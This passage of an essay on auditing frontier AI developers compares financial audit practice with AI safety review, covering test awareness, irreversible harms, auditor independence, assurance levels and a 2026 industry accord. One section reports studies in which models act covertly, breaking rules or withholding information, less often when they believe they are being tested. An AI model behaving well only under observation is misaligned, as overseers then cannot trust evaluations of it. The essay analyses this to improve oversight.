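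Auditors sometimes have to work without such help, as with an estimate for a single lawsuit or a fair value based on unobservable inputs. These cases show that auditors can examine such figures, but not that the examination makes the figures dependable. Christensen and colleagues doubted that auditors could provide the required assurance on the most uncertain fair values.

Reviewers could learn more from events short of a disaster, such as sandbox escapes, successful attacks on filters and unanswered alerts, which happen often enough to study. If developers reported these events to a shared body in a common format, reviewers could compare forecasts with outcomes across the industry.

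Insurance premiums could provide something like a market price for AI risk. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments decide on insurers' requests to exclude AI risks, and require frontier developers that sell to the state to carry explicit cover. An insurer loses money if it sets its premiums too low, so a premium would be an outside estimate of the risk from a company with a reason not to underestimate it. Premiums would be less informative about the worst cases, because insurers have no more past catastrophes to study than anyone else and usually cap what they will pay.

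These measures would improve estimates of common, smaller harms. To estimate the risk of a catastrophe from those, a reviewer would still have to assume how many escapes or successful attacks lead to one, and there is no good way to test that assumption in advance.

### A model that recognises the test

An AI model may behave better when it recognises a test, whereas a component does not fail less often because an auditor is counting its failures. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, published joint experiments on covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information from a user. After they trained two OpenAI models to reason about rules against such actions before responding, the rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

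The trained models also reasoned more often that they might be in a test. The researchers altered this reasoning and found that models acted covertly less often when they believed they were being tested, and more often when they did not. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in ordinary use.

Invented figures show how much this could matter. Suppose a model breaks its rules in 10% of the runs it believes are real, but in only 0.5% of those it recognises as tests:

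| Share of tests the model recognises | Rule-breaking that testers measure | Rule-breaking in real use |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 5.25% | 10% |
| 90% | 1.45% | 10% |

A new version that recognised 90% of tests instead of 50% would seem more than three times safer, even though its behaviour in real use had not changed. A reviewer comparing the two versions' scores could mistake the difference for progress.

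The problem has already limited what testers can conclude. In early 2026, Apollo tested early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Anthropic's system card, Apollo saw no egregious misbehaviour, but the model mentioned so often that it might be in a test that Apollo did not expect to learn much about its alignment without substantial further experiments. An auditor with so little usable evidence would decline to give an opinion. AISI had a similar reservation about its September 2026 tests of GPT-6 Astra.

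Auditors face a different form of this problem because managers can prepare for a visit. A manager might move stock between warehouses so that it is counted twice. To guard against this, the auditor can arrive unannounced and count both warehouses on the same day. AI reviewers could examine samples of a model's real work, or build tests from real tasks that contain fewer clues that the model is being tested.

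Reviewers with access to a model's internal workings could suppress the signals associated with recognising a test. When Anthropic tried this on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, misbehaviour increased in some tests. The ordinary scores had not shown this, but an outside reviewer could repeat the work only with unusually deep access.

Laws or contracts could provide that access, but they could not guarantee that the methods work, because researchers cannot yet show that a model has no other way of recognising a test. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors at the highest of their four assurance levels to be able to rule out material deception by the company. But even if the company is honest, its model could mislead both the company and the auditor.

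### Errors that nobody can reverse

Watching a model in real use could also reveal a problem too late. If the manufacturer's provision is too low, the company can raise it the next year, and it can restate accounts that were materially wrong, although investors may never recover their losses, as at Miller Energy. But OpenAI cannot recall the weights of gpt-oss-120b from everyone who has copied them, and nobody can reverse the deaths from an engineered epidemic.

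The two possible mistakes therefore have very different costs. Let *p* be the probability that a model is dangerous, *L* the loss from releasing a dangerous model and *C* the cost of holding back a safe one. Releasing the model has the lower expected cost only if:

*p* × *L* < (1 − *p*) × *C*

which means that *p* must be below *C* / (*C* + *L*). If the two mistakes are equally costly, the developer should release the model whenever it is more likely safe than dangerous. If releasing a dangerous model is 1,000 times as costly, the probability of danger has to be below about 0.1%.

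Accounting rules also treat some errors unequally. Under IAS 37, the international rule on provisions, a company generally records a loss from a lawsuit once the loss is more likely than not, but cannot record a possible gain until it is virtually certain. An AI framework could set similarly unequal limits. The rule that a developer must show its whole supported range is below a threshold already puts the burden of proof on the developer claiming safety.

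*L* is hard to choose. People disagree about how to value a small chance of a very large number of deaths, and a high enough figure would prevent the release of almost any model. Caution also has drawbacks, since stricter filters block legitimate research and a delayed model cannot help anyone fix software. Many harms can also be reversed, for example by closing an abusive customer's account or withdrawing a model that runs only on the developer's own computers. Releasing a model in stages, as OpenAI did with Astra's strongest cyber tools, keeps more of these options available.

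Institutions can respond to the risk of irreversible harm by changing when the review happens. An auditor usually signs the report after the year-end, whereas an AI reviewer needs to finish before the release, or before staff connect a dangerous model to the internet. That may leave little time. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that in the US order, the government asks for a month of access to advanced models before publication, down from 90 days in an earlier draft.

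### Models that change between audits

Annual accounts cover a fixed period, and the auditor can examine that period after it has ended. Between May and September 2026, Anthropic made findings under its CB-2 threshold on at least five models. A reviewer who reported once a year would have reviewed most of those models after customers had started using them.

Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. Like Gomez and colleagues, they would examine governance less often than models. They would also add reviews after a new release or serious incident, and automated monitoring to catch changes in a model's behaviour or settings.

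ISSA 5000, an existing assurance standard, has a useful rule on reusing old work. A practitioner can rely on an earlier test of a control after confirming that nothing relevant has changed, but must still test that control at least once in every three engagements, and must test some controls in every engagement. If a control has changed in a way that matters, or protects against one of the highest risks, the practitioner must test it again in the current engagement.

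At an AI developer, this might allow a reviewer to reuse an earlier test of who can approve a release, but not a test of a retrained classifier or of any safeguard against biological weapons. The reviewer would also need a rule for unchanged filters, because a filter's approval for an older model does not carry over to a stronger one.

This difference is among the easiest to reduce. Reviewers would need permanent access, enough staff to respond to each release, and the power to withdraw an old conclusion. They would probably also need AI tools to keep up, and would have to check those tools for errors, such as the ones METR's agents made while reading the Hugging Face transcripts.

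### The auditor's legal standing

METR needed OpenAI's agreement to examine those transcripts, while a financial auditor has a much stronger position:

| | Auditor of a US public company | Outside reviewer of an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for access | The company needs an audit to meet its reporting duties | The developer usually agrees to it by contract |
| Permission to do the work | The firm must register with the PCAOB | No general licence exists |
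| Checks on the reviewer | PCAOB inspectors examine selected audits | No equivalent inspectorate |
| Control of the report | The auditor decides the opinion | The developer may be able to block or remove confidential material |
| Penalty for poor work | Fines, suspension or lawsuits | Mainly damage to reputation, and any liability under the contract |
| Payment | The client pays | Arrangements vary; METR took no fee for its Hugging Face investigation |

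In Britain, the Companies Act 2006 gives auditors a right of access to a company's books at all times. In the United States, executives can break securities law by misleading their auditors. An auditor who cannot get the evidence can decline to give an opinion, which causes the company serious trouble with investors and regulators. By contrast, an AI developer that refuses to give a reviewer evidence may only have to leave a paragraph out of its system card.

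These powers do not guarantee good audits, as the PCAOB's deficiency rates show. Clients also pay their auditors, which gives auditors a reason to keep management happy. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment with environmental auditors in Gujarat, India. It compared the usual system, in which factories chose and paid their auditors, with one that assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their work. Auditors under the new system reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, and pollution is easier to measure than AI risk, but the results suggest that AI reviewers do not have to copy financial auditing's practice of having clients pay their auditors.

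Brundage and colleagues propose mandatory disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and audit firms. They also want a non-profit body like the PCAOB to oversee the auditors. It would have government-approved standards and could hold auditors accountable, for example by revoking their accreditation.

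Governments could also do the most sensitive work themselves. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine American audit regimes, including those for aircraft, medical software and company accounts. Public bodies were more involved when risks were uncertain, outsiders could suffer serious harm, the information was sensitive and claims were expensive to check. On that basis, the paper recommends that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests that require access to a model's internal workings. Private firms could handle governance and security audits under public supervision.

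They estimate that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of staff for this. Their nine cases show how governments have divided the work, but the study did not measure how effective the audits were, so it cannot show which division works best.

### How much assurance a review gives

If reviewers have such different access, readers need to know what each review can support. Brundage and colleagues' four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) are meant for this purpose:

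| Level | What it means | Recommended use |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The reviewer relies heavily on company information and mainly assesses a particular system | Starting point for frontier AI in general |
| AAL-2 | The reviewer sees more non-public information, relies less on company statements and looks at risk across the company | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | The reviewer takes fewer assumptions for granted and examines more of the company | Research and early trials, because it is not yet feasible |
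| AAL-4 | The reviewer can rule out material deception by the company | Research first, then trials |

AALs differ from limited and reasonable assurance, which describe how much support a practitioner has for a conclusion about whether something meets set criteria. An AAL also describes how much of the company the reviewer examined and how much they had to trust the company. Even an AAL-4 review would not establish how much risk is acceptable.

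In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to accepting embedded outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators who work inside a developer could see unfinished tests and early warnings that a visitor would miss. This could help a review reach AAL-2, if the evaluators can examine company-wide decisions as well as models. But a company's promise does not give them the legal position of an auditor, and their independence would depend on who appoints them, who can remove them and whether they can publish an unwelcome finding.

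### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, six companies agreed to go further when the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the accord has four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it morally binding.

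The external auditor assesses whether the controls are working as intended. To review a judgment that an AI model's safeguards are sufficient, the auditor would also need to assess whether they were designed to be strong enough, because a filter can work exactly as designed and still be too weak for the model it is used with.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord does not establish a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. The companies plan to meet regularly to agree on standards and best practices. Until they agree, auditors could apply different criteria, as happened with the European platform audits.

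The signatories met government officials on December 3 and agreed on a timetable, which Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* sets out:

- By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its internal controls in place.
- By January 31, 2027, each company is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aims to have held a meeting of its board committee on compliance.

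The deadline for hiring the auditor is a month before the deadline for the standards the auditor will need. This could help if the auditor challenges weak standards before the company adopts them. But an auditor who helps write the standards would later be checking their own work, which independence rules in financial auditing are supposed to prevent.

The Super Intelligence Force is the government body that follows up the accord. Its leader, director of national intelligence Jay Clayton, chaired the SEC when it approved AS 2501 in 2019. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence Force' on AI* (2026) reports that the task force will consult consumers, public interest groups and AI companies, among others. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory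 organisation for safety and security standards.

An organisation run by the AI companies under review could write technical criteria faster than a legislature, but it would face doubts about whether it would discipline its own members. The American accounting profession faced the same doubts when it largely regulated its own audits of public companies, until Congress created the PCAOB in 2002 after the Enron and WorldCom scandals.

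The accord could still acquire some legal force. *What's In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, notes that voluntary commitments can shape expectations of reasonable conduct over time, even for companies that did not sign. A court might ask why a developer had no outside auditor when its main competitors did. That would give developers a reason to hire an auditor, but it would not give the auditor any right to information.

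### State laws and bills

American states have considered stronger arrangements, such as Illinois SB 315, which provides for independent audits from 2028. An audit requirement would address one weakness of the accord, since companies could no longer opt out. But the start date is more than a year away, and developers released several generations of models in 2026 alone. Auditors will also need criteria by then, or they will spend much of their time checking whether each company followed its own policy.

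California's AB 1405, introduced in 2025, proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way for people to report misconduct by those on it. A register would help developers and the public identify auditors, but registration is a much weaker check than the PCAOB's inspections of audit firms' work.

As introduced, SB 813, a California bill from the same year, would instead have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. A developer could have used the certificate as a defence in some lawsuits over injury or property damage. That defence would give developers a strong reason to seek a review voluntarily, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. A mistaken certificate could also leave an injured person with a weaker claim. The state would therefore have to supervise the certifiers closely and withdraw approval from those with low standards.

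According to Brown, an April 2026 Virginia law told a legislative commission to assess whether independent verification organisations for AI would be feasible, and to report by November 1. The commission had to consider whether measurable indicators of risk exist and how well current methods can test safeguards. Auditors will need answers to both questions before they can judge a developer's claims, even if a state licenses them and gives them access by law.
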